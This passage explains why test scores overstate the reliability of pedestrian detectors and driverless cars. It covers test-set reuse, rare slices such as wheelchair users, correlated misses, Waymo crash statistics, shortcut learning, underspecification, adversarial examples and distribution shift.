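The guarantee also fails if the team uses the test set to choose the model. Suppose it trains 100 detectors, each with a true miss rate of 5 per cent, and tests them all on the same 10,000 pedestrians. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring detector will typically show a miss rate of about 4.5 per cent, although it is no better than the others.

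In practice the bias is likely to be smaller, because, as *Planning for Mistakes* notes, models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. The team can also allow for the selection by fixing the list of 100 models before the test and using a Hoeffding margin that covers all of them at once, which is 2.0 points instead of 1.4. This correction does not work if engineers look at the errors, adjust the training and test again, because each new model then depends on the images used to test it. After months of this, the engineers have partly used the test set as training data, even though they never computed a gradient from it.

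The simplest remedy is to keep separate data for the final test. Patel and Jung used 10 per cent of their frames to define a list of candidate thresholds, 45 per cent to select a threshold and the remaining 45 per cent to test it. In an earlier paper, they selected thresholds on all their frames and had no data left to check the result. Splitting the data this way is difficult when independent recordings are scarce, and a team that fails the final test needs new recordings before it can repeat the test.

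### What an average leaves out

Like the training loss, the true error is an average in which each slice counts in proportion to its size. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user but finds everyone else is 99.99 per cent accurate, the same accuracy as the train's obstacle detector in *Planning for Mistakes*.

A test set of 30,000 pedestrians would contain three wheelchair users on average, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains none, in which case the detector passes without a miss. If it contains three, the detector misses all of them and shows an error rate of 1 in 10,000. An engineer who looks only at the total has no reason to suspect that the three misses have a common cause.

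To find out how well the detector handles one slice of the data, such as wheelchair users, the team has to calculate a separate error rate for that slice from enough examples. If the detector finds all five wheelchair users in a test set, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate for them is still 45 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the team needs 299 independent wheelchair users and no misses. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, the team would have to record about three million pedestrians to include that many by chance.

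It is much cheaper to seek out wheelchair users or invite them to be filmed. The overall average then no longer reflects the mix of people on the street, unless the team weights each slice by its real share. Checking many slices also raises the chance that at least one passes falsely. To keep that chance below 5 per cent across 20 slices, the team needs about 600 examples in each instead of 299.

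A team that can't show good enough performance on a slice may exclude it from the operational design domain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Tesla recently extended its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. When asked why the service could not run later, Elon Musk said the company was working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. A company can't exclude wheelchair users in this way, because they may be on the street whenever its cars run.

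### From missed frames to harm

Even with an accurate miss rate for every slice, a team can't tell how often the vehicle will hurt someone. Most misses are harmless because the person is on the far pavement or the detector finds them again a moment later. A camera that takes ten frames per second gives the detector many chances to find someone before the vehicle has to brake.

For this reason, Burton wants safety requirements to specify the distance at which the detector must find people and how many wrong outputs in a row the system can tolerate. For example, a vehicle might cope with four consecutive misses but not five.

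If the detector misses 1 per cent of frames and each miss is independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. But with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring frames, the probability of another miss straight after the first is

0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80.

If each outcome depends only on the one before it, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.80⁴, or about 1 in 240. The miss rate per frame is 1 per cent in both cases, so a team that reports only this figure can't tell them apart.

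In the worst case, the detector misses the same 1 per cent of people in every frame and always finds everyone else. The probability of missing a person in five frames is then 1 per cent, and extra frames do not help. A second copy of the same model would not help either, since it would miss the same people.

Tracking software, other sensors and the planner can each prevent a missed detection from causing harm, or add to the danger, as the rules in the Tempe vehicle did. Counting crashes on the road is the most direct way to measure the combined result.

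### How far a vehicle must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how much driving this would take. Their benchmark was the 2013 rates for US drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
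|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three again, this time to miles instead of pedestrians. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles were safe by test driving them before selling them. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

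That fleet became Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost exactly the distance in the first cell of the table, but that distance applies only if there are no deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles, one of them in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault.

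At the 2013 rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the measured difference is far larger than 20 per cent. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with a predicted 58 for human drivers. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93. Allowing for chance, a count of seven is consistent with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 over that distance, which is still far below 93.

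The estimates have changed little as the mileage has grown. Quartz (2026) reported that the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 92 per cent in Waymo's update at 170 million miles and 94 per cent at over 220 million miles in March 2026. Raw crash counts rose in Los Angeles County, but the fleet was also growing. The Los Angeles Times counted 69 reported Waymo crashes there in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 2026 crashes.

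All these reductions come from Waymo's own analysis and depend on how it estimates the human crash rate. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) notes that the institute included a broader range of crashes than Waymo did, so the two percentages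 are not directly comparable.

Crash rates are averages too, and they vary by place. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Most of this gap comes from the benchmark crash rate for human drivers, which is nearly three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. The record also covers only the places and conditions where the fleet drives. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz point out that the vehicles use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

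A robotaxi fleet's driving record is evidence about the whole vehicle, which has several kinds of sensor and software that can make up for a pedestrian detector missing a person. It does not show how often any one perception model fails. The record also builds up over years, while engineers keep changing the software. A newly trained detector has no driving record, and its developers can rely on an older version's record only if they can show that the new one is at least as good in the situations that matter.

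## Why models rely on cues their designers did not intend

A detector can find people in the test images for the wrong reason. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in the training images stand on a pavement or a zebra crossing. A model that responds to paving slabs and white stripes will score well on a test set from the same streets, but it may miss someone who walks into the road where there is no crossing. A model can learn from its data a rule similar to the one people wrote for the Tempe vehicle, which assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

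Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers meant the model to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) all separated the two classes, so a test set with the same layout could not show which one the network used. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule.

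### Why an easy cue wins

The loss does not measure which part of the image the model used to produce its output, so the model can lower the loss by relying on any cue that predicts the label.

Suppose a team trains a classifier on equal numbers of photographs of cows and camels, with 95 per cent of the cows standing on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. The network can detect the colour of the ground from almost any patch of the image, but it has to combine edges over several layers to recognise an animal's shape. Suppose also that shape identifies the animal correctly only 90 per cent of the time, because some animals are far away or partly hidden, and that the two cues are wrong independently of each other.

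Sand is 19 times as common under a camel as under a cow (0.95/0.05), and a cow-like shape is 9 times as common in a cow as in a camel (0.90/0.10). For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the odds are therefore 19 to 9 in favour of "camel". A model that uses both cues optimally classifies by the ground whenever they conflict, so it gives the same answers as a model that ignores the animal.

| Test photographs | Best use of both cues | Shape only |
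|---|---|---|
| As collected | 95% | 90% |
| Ground chosen at random | 50% | 90% |
| Grass and sand exchanged | 5% | 90% |

A held-out test set resembles the first row, so a team that goes by its test score will reject the model that recognises animals.

Better shape recognition solves only part of the problem. If shape is right 98 per cent of the time, its odds of 49 to 1 outweigh the background's 19 to 1 whenever the two conflict. A cow on sand then gets odds of 49 to 19, or a confidence of 0.72, while a cow on grass gets 0.999. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would still discard the cow on sand.

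Training also slows down the learning of harder cues once an easy one works. With cross-entropy loss, each image pulls on the model's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. At the start p is about 0.5 for every image, so the average pull is 0.5. Once the model has learned to give 0.95 to the animal that usually stands on that ground, the average pull is

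0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

The pressure to learn shape has dropped by four fifths before the network has a usable shape cue. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) also notes, in its review of earlier research, that networks tend to learn easier features rather than those that make up the object, as long as the easier ones are enough to classify correctly.

The team could weaken the ground cue by collecting more images of cows on sand and camels on grass. If only 80 per cent of each animal stood on their usual ground, the odds from the ground would fall to 4 to 1. The odds from shape are 9 to 1, so the model would follow shape whenever the two cues conflicted. Designers can also rule out some shortcuts through their choice of architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used position to separate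 stars from moons.

### Animals in new places and children's chest scans

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

To measure the effect, Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The background is nearly the same in every image from a given camera, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images taken on even days at ten of the places. They then tested it on images taken on odd days at the same ten places, and on images from nine places it had never seen, where the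 mix of species was similar overall.

| Error rate of the classifier | Places seen in training | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19% | 41% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping away most of the background halved the error rate, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new places as at those seen in training. Background therefore explains only part of the gap. New places also had different cameras, lighting and vegetation, and some of these differences remain inside the crop. Adding more images of the same places hardly helped. Accuracy at new places was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the cropped training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them.

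The performance of a detector that only had to locate the animals fell much less. Its average precision, a combined measure of missed animals and false alarms, dropped from about 77 to 71 per cent, and the gap nearly closed when the researchers used the most confident detection from each burst of images. This is encouraging for pedestrian detectors, which also see each person in many frames, although the results come from 2018 networks.

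Shortcuts have made some medical models useless for their purpose. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe models that researchers trained early in the pandemic to recognise COVID-19 in chest scans. For the healthy comparison group, the researchers used a popular collection of children's scans. Age therefore predicted the label, and the models learned to separate adults from children. They would score well on a test set from the same two sources, but in a clinic for adults they could report the disease in nearly everyone.

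Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, this was enough to predict it reasonably well, but not on scans from hospitals the detector had not been trained on.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the cow example, the data favoured the wrong cue. Sometimes the data favour neither cue, and chance decides. Let b be 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let s be 1 for a cow-like shape and −1 for a camel-like one. The model computes the score

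w_b·b + w_s·s

and answers "cow" if it is positive. Suppose this time that every cow stands on grass, every camel stands on sand and every shape is clear. Then b and s are equal in every photograph, and the loss depends only on the sum w_b + w_s. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference keeps whatever value it had at the random start.

For a cow on sand, b is −1 and s is 1, so the score is w_s − w_b, the difference that training never changed. If each weight is equally likely to start out larger, half of all training runs produce a model that gets every cow on sand right, and the other half one that gets every cow on sand wrong. All the models eventually score 100 per cent on held-out photographs.

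Training can yield many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere, which is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with identical code, data and settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a huge image collection, and trained them further on ImageNet, varying only the seed and how they set the initial weights for this stage.

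They then gave the models stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. Two used degraded copies of ImageNet images, and a third, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
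| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The drop in the averages shows that the stress tests are hard, but the evidence for underspecification is in the standard deviations. The accuracies of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average recognised 22 per cent of the pixelated images, and a copy one below recognised 17 per cent. If the data alone determined how a model fails, all the copies would have failed alike. The ordinary test score did not reliably indicate which copies would do better.

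Models with the same accuracy can also classify individual images differently. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 25 per cent of the ordinary images of objects that also appear in ObjectNet, and to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical model for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in some of their random starting weights, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on this camera than on the standard test set. Two versions whose confidence scores matched on the four familiar camera types differed markedly on the new one. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem.

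The copies also shared weaknesses, as one would expect of models trained on the same data. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and the seed affected how badly each did.

A correct training procedure therefore does not determine the model's behaviour. Certigrad's theorem about gradients would hold equally for the runs that produced the best and worst of the 50 copies. Recording the seed lets a team reproduce a model, but gives no reason to expect a good one. Test results apply to one set of weights, so a team that retrains with the same code and data but a new seed has to repeat the stress tests as well as the ordinary test.

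### Adversarial examples

Some cues are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed very slightly to make the model's output wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although people see no difference from the original.

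Tiny changes to an image can change a model's prediction because their effects add up over many values. Suppose a model scores a cue by adding up the 3,072 values in a small image, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every value by 0.01 in a random direction shifts the score by only about 0.06, because the effects mostly cancel out. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3.1, which is enough to overturn a confident prediction.

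In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples exploit cues that predict the label. For years, many researchers had regarded these examples as aberrations unrelated to anything useful the network had learned. "Bug" in the title means a quirk of the trained model, not a defect in a program.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an opponent makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

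E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an opponent can cancel or reverse it.

Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

1. They trained a standard classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. They assigned each training image a wrong target class by a fixed rule, so that all images of one class got the same wrong target.
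3. They altered each image slightly until the classifier gave the target class. To a person, a dog still looked like a dog.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class, which made the whole training set look mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. To a person, every training image appeared to have the wrong label. A network that learned only the visible shapes would have repeated those wrong labels on the test and scored close to zero. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. When the researchers chose the target classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3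 per cent.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. It does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a pattern invisible to people if both predict the label equally well. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned similar patterns from similar data.

### Disputes over what the experiment means

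The alterations may also have contained faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple linear model that could use only robust features. Trained on the images with random targets, the model reached 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so visible features account for part of the random-target result. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, so the 43.7 per cent obtained under that rule is the stronger evidence.

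*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not contain useful features. Nakkiran searched for image alterations that fooled one network but not a group of others. These nearly always fooled the intended network, but only 0.8 per cent also fooled a newly trained one, compared with 52 per cent of alterations made by a standard method. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his alterations, the new network classified only 2.5 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly.

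In another of Nakkiran's experiments, a network learned to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, using training data with 10 per cent wrong labels. A simple rule could have classified the images correctly even after very large changes to them. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, tiny changes made it misclassify almost every test image. Ilyas and colleagues had never claimed that useful features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They argue that removing the other causes will not eliminate adversarial examples.

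Buckner, a philosopher, accepts that the patterns predict labels but questions whether they are real properties of the objects. He proposes a third category besides signal and noise, the artefact. A lens flare, for example, helps predict where the sun is, but it comes from how the lens handles light and is not an object in the scene. Non-robust features might similarly result from how a network processes images. They might also be real features that people cannot perceive, like the additional colours some birds see. Buckner suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature has predictable effects in the world. He adds that the answer can depend on the purpose. An engineer who needs a detector to withstand tampering has reason to reject a fragile pattern even if it is real.

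Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more recent explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. The overlap normally does little harm, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and make their combined interference large. In small artificial networks, more overlap made the models easier to fool, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. They write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. All the explanations discussed here apply to networks whose training code has no bugs.

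### Robust accuracy and altered road signs

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the program searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image and then minimises the loss on the altered image. Weights that rely on fragile patterns then no longer achieve a low loss. But some of those patterns help on ordinary images, so accuracy on those images often falls, as it did for the networks in the verification competition.

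The public benchmark RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly after an attack. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised it much above 70 per cent. A verifier's proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while figures based on attacks are an upper bound, because a stronger attack may find harmful changes that the current ones miss.

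Attacks also work on physical objects. Buckner describes a 2017 demonstration in which decals on a stop sign, some resembling ordinary graffiti, made a recognition system classify it as a yield sign. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a sticker on a station platform that a driverless train mistakes for an obstacle. A production vehicle, however, captures a sign in many frames, from changing distances, and may also have the sign on its map. An attack's success rate against a single model is therefore a poor estimate of its success against a commercial vehicle, so engineers have to test the vehicle as a whole.

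A low error rate on a test set offers little protection against an attacker. It estimates how often the model fails on images drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the images. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that even a very accurate model can therefore be wrong most of the time under attack.

### How engineers look for unintended cues

Engineers who suspect that a detector relies on the background can test this by cutting pedestrians out of their images and pasting them onto other scenes. Pasting leaves unnatural edges and mismatched lighting, which may also cause misses, so as a control they paste some pedestrians onto backgrounds similar to the originals. Suppose the detector finds 96 per cent of the people in the original images, 91 per cent of those pasted onto a different pavement, and 70 per cent of those pasted onto an open road. Pasting accounts for about 5 points of the loss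 and the change of surroundings for the other 21.

New recordings have no pasted edges. Like Beery and colleagues, a team can hold out whole places, such as every image from one city. A drop in accuracy there is realistic evidence of a problem, but cities differ in many ways, and the team still has to find out which difference caused the drop.

An engineer can test whether a model relies on a particular cue by making a counterfactual image, a copy that differs from the original in one respect. For example, the engineer might erase the stripes of a crossing but leave the person in place. If the model's box around the person disappears, the model was relying on the stripes in that image. D'Amour and colleagues call such comparisons contrastive evaluations. The engineer can also erase the person and leave the street. If the box remains, the surroundings alone were enough to produce it. Geirhos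 and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Such a pair is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a difference between two cities, provided the edit changes nothing else. Editing software may blur the area or leave faint traces, and a network can respond to patterns that the engineer can't see. If the output stays the same in 300 independent pairs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of similar images that the edit would affect. This bound doesn't apply to other edits or to images unlike those in the test.

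An attribution map shows which parts of an image affect the model's score, without altering the image. The simplest type calculates how much the score would change with each pixel and displays the result as a heat map. If the map highlights the crossing instead of the person, that is a useful warning that the detector may rely on an unintended cue. Highlighting on the person is much weaker evidence that the detector works as intended, because the map shows where the model responds but not which feature it responds to. The detector could be responding to a high-visibility jacket and might miss the same person in a dark coat. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models use non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A method that produces tidier maps may do so by hiding patterns the model depends on. Engineers can use maps to choose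 what to test next, but they need an altered or new image to confirm what they suspect.

Swapped backgrounds and counterfactual images test only the cues that someone thought of. The team must still decide how much context a detector may use. Surroundings can help it recognise a blurred figure in the distance, and people also recognise objects faster where they expect to see them. According to Geirhos and colleagues, though, missing context impairs people's judgements much less than it does models'. A team could let context raise confidence but require the detector to find a clearly visible person anywhere in the road.

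### Do larger models still do this?

Larger models trained on more data do better on stress tests. BiT was right about twice as often as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and five times as often on low-contrast images. But copies of BiT still differed from one another, and on low-contrast images they differed more than copies of ResNet-50 did. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large datasets contain systematic biases, such as cows appearing on grass because they graze there.

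The same reasoning applies to vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Pictures whose captions mention cows tend to show grass, so grass helps the model match a picture to its caption. A larger collection includes more pictures of cows on beaches, but they do not necessarily make up a larger share of the cow pictures.

Researchers are still working on the problem that Beery and colleagues measured. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to recognise animals across geographical regions and tests it on Beery and colleagues' images from the American Southwest and on photographs from the African savanna. This suggests that the problem persists, but does not show how much it affects the largest current models.

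Carmakers that build a detector on a large pre-trained model can count how many pedestrians in their own recordings stand away from a crossing, but they often can't do the same for the pre-training images, which shaped most of the model's weights. When they can't, they have to work out which cues the model learned from those images by observing how the finished detector behaves.

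## What happens when conditions change after training

A test score measures how well a detector performs in the conditions shown in the test images. The detector's weights stay fixed after training, but conditions can change when winter comes, the company opens a service in another city, or a supplier changes the camera. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Such a shift can make a detector miss many more people than it did in its tests, even though the code has not changed.

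### Four kinds of change

Conditions can change in how often they occur, in how things look, in what the labels mean, and through the arrival of new kinds of object. To tell these apart, divide the pedestrians on the road into slices that do not overlap and write the detector's miss rate as

R = Σₛ πₛ Rₛ,

where πₛ is the share of pedestrians in slice s and Rₛ is the miss rate within that slice.

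If only the frequency of conditions changes, the shares πₛ change but the miss rates Rₛ stay the same. In a medical example from the National Academies, a team trains an imaging system at a university hospital, and another hospital uses it on a very different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas. Because training favours common cases, the overall error rate rises when rare ones become common.

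If images look different from those used in training, the miss rates within the slices change, even if the mix of people and scenes stays the same. Fog, a scratched lens, a camera with different colours, and the move from simulated training images to real ones can all cause this.

If a label's definition changes, the correct answer for the same image can change too. Suppose annotators counted people on electric scooters as pedestrians, and the company later decides to count them as cyclists because they move faster. The detector still labels these riders as pedestrians, which is now wrong, even though the streets look the same.

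The training data has no examples of objects that first appear on the road after training. A detector with the classes "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" can only label a delivery robot as one of these or fail to detect it. The National Academies expect vehicles to encounter new kinds of objects even within their operational design domain. Engineers then have to collect data on the new object, retrain the perception model and adapt the planning software.

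Moving a detector to another city can involve all four kinds of change, with more cyclists, different paving, different labelling rules and types of vehicle that were not in its training data.

### The same detector with more night driving

Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 11 per cent at night. If 10 per cent of the pedestrians it meets are in night scenes, its overall miss rate is

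0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

The company then extends its service into the evening, and night scenes rise to 50 per cent:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%.

The detector now misses 6,000 of every 100,000 pedestrians instead of 2,000, although its code and weights have not changed. If the company had promised a miss rate of at most 3 per cent, it would have broken that promise as soon as night scenes passed 20 per cent.

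A change in the mix of conditions is the easiest kind of shift to deal with. A team that knows the miss rate for each slice of the data, such as day or night images, can calculate the average for the new mix before the service changes, without labelling new images. It can also set a separate limit for each slice. If the detector misses at most 3 per cent both by day and at night, its average miss rate cannot exceed 3 per cent, whatever the mix.

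However, this calculation can be wrong if the slices are too coarse. The 11 per cent miss rate at night may itself be an average of 5 per cent on lit streets and 35 per cent on unlit ones, with four fifths of night-time pedestrians on lit streets. If the service expands to suburbs where half of the night-time pedestrians are on unlit streets, the miss rate at night rises to 20 per cent, which a team that recorded only "day" and "night" would not have expected.

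### A bound on the error in new conditions

Learning theory has a general result for the case where more than the mix changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered models that sort inputs into two classes. Call the training conditions S and the new conditions T. For every model f that the training method could produce,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

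The model's error in the new conditions is at most the sum of its error in the old ones, a measure of how different the two sets of inputs are, and the combined error of the single model that does best across both.

Two models of the same type disagree on some share of inputs in S and some share in T. The middle term, ½d(S, T), is the largest difference between these two shares over all possible pairs of models. The last term is λ = R_S(f\*) + R_T(f\*), where f\* is the model that minimizes this sum.

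The proof takes three steps:

1. If f is wrong about a new input, either f\* is wrong about it too or the two models disagree. So R_T(f) is at most R_T(f\*) plus their rate of disagreement in T.
2. By definition, their rate of disagreement in T exceeds the one in S by at most ½d(S, T).
3. Whenever they disagree about an input from S, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in S is at most R_S(f) + R_S(f\*).

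Adding these up gives the bound.

A team can estimate R_S(f) from its test set. It can in principle estimate d(S, T) from unlabelled recordings, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require labels. But λ includes an error rate in the new conditions, which the team cannot measure without labels from those conditions.

Suppose the scooter riders make up 4 per cent of the examples and the detector classified everyone correctly under the old rule. R_S(f) is then zero, and d(S, T) is also zero because the images have not changed. Any model must be wrong about each scooter rider under either the old rule or the new one, so λ is 4 per cent. That is also the detector's error under the new rule, and unlabelled recordings would not reveal it.

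The bound is rarely useful as a number for large networks. Two networks that can memorise random labels can also agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night-time one, which makes ½d(S, T) equal to 1. Networks from ordinary training runs differ less, but still a lot. The two copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues compared disagreed 26 percentage points more often on ObjectNet than on ordinary images. The two-class theorem does not apply directly to ImageNet's thousand classes, but this gap suggests how loose such a bound would be. A team has to label some images from new conditions to learn how a detector performs in them.

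### What the benchmarks found up to 2021

Several groups have tested image classifiers under changed conditions. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged the ImageNet test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. They compared newer networks, including ResNet-50, with AlexNet, which dates from 2012. ResNet-50 made about 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and about 77 per cent as many on damaged ones. The damage raised both networks' error rates by about the same number of percentage points, so the progress on clean images from AlexNet to ResNet-50 had done little to reduce the effect of damage.

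Software added the fog in these images, and it may not match real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. Simulated test scenes have the same problem. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead collected new photographs, following the procedure for the original test set as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best models on the old set were still the best on the new one, so years of tuning to the old images did not seem to explain the drop.

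A later analysis attributed most of the drop in accuracy to how the new test images were selected. Recht and colleagues had chosen photographs by how many crowd workers agreed with the label. With only a few workers per image, some hard photographs got high scores by luck, so the new set ended up harder than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated that correcting for this left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. A small flaw in how people select test images can therefore be mistaken for a serious weakness in a model.

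Larger shifts occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets in which the training and test data came from different hospitals, regions, cameras or periods. A network trained to recognise tumours in images of lymph-node tissue classified about 93 per cent of new images correctly when they came from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only about 70 per cent when they came from another hospital. Training methods designed for such shifts did not consistently do better than ordinary training.

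A model's accuracy before conditions change often predicts its accuracy afterward. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted one against the other for many models and found that the points often lay close to a line, including for photographs from camera traps. Where this holds, a team that improves its ordinary test score can expect to do better in the new conditions too. Accuracy may still be much lower in the new conditions, so even the model that ranks first in both may be too inaccurate to use there.

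The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation for the tissue images and for some artificial corruptions. In the cow example, the model that used only shape had the lower test score but did far better when grass and sand were swapped. Teney and colleagues later found the same reversal in real datasets. A team can confirm whether accuracy follows the line in a particular new condition only with labels from that condition.

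### Driving and vision-language models since 2025

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) report a similar correlation for perception on vehicles in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. They tested 33 models that combine images from cameras around the car into a map seen from above, under eight kinds of degradation, such as darkness, snow and a failed camera. Models that did better on clean data also tended to do better on degraded data. Pre-training on other images and using several frames in sequence both helped.

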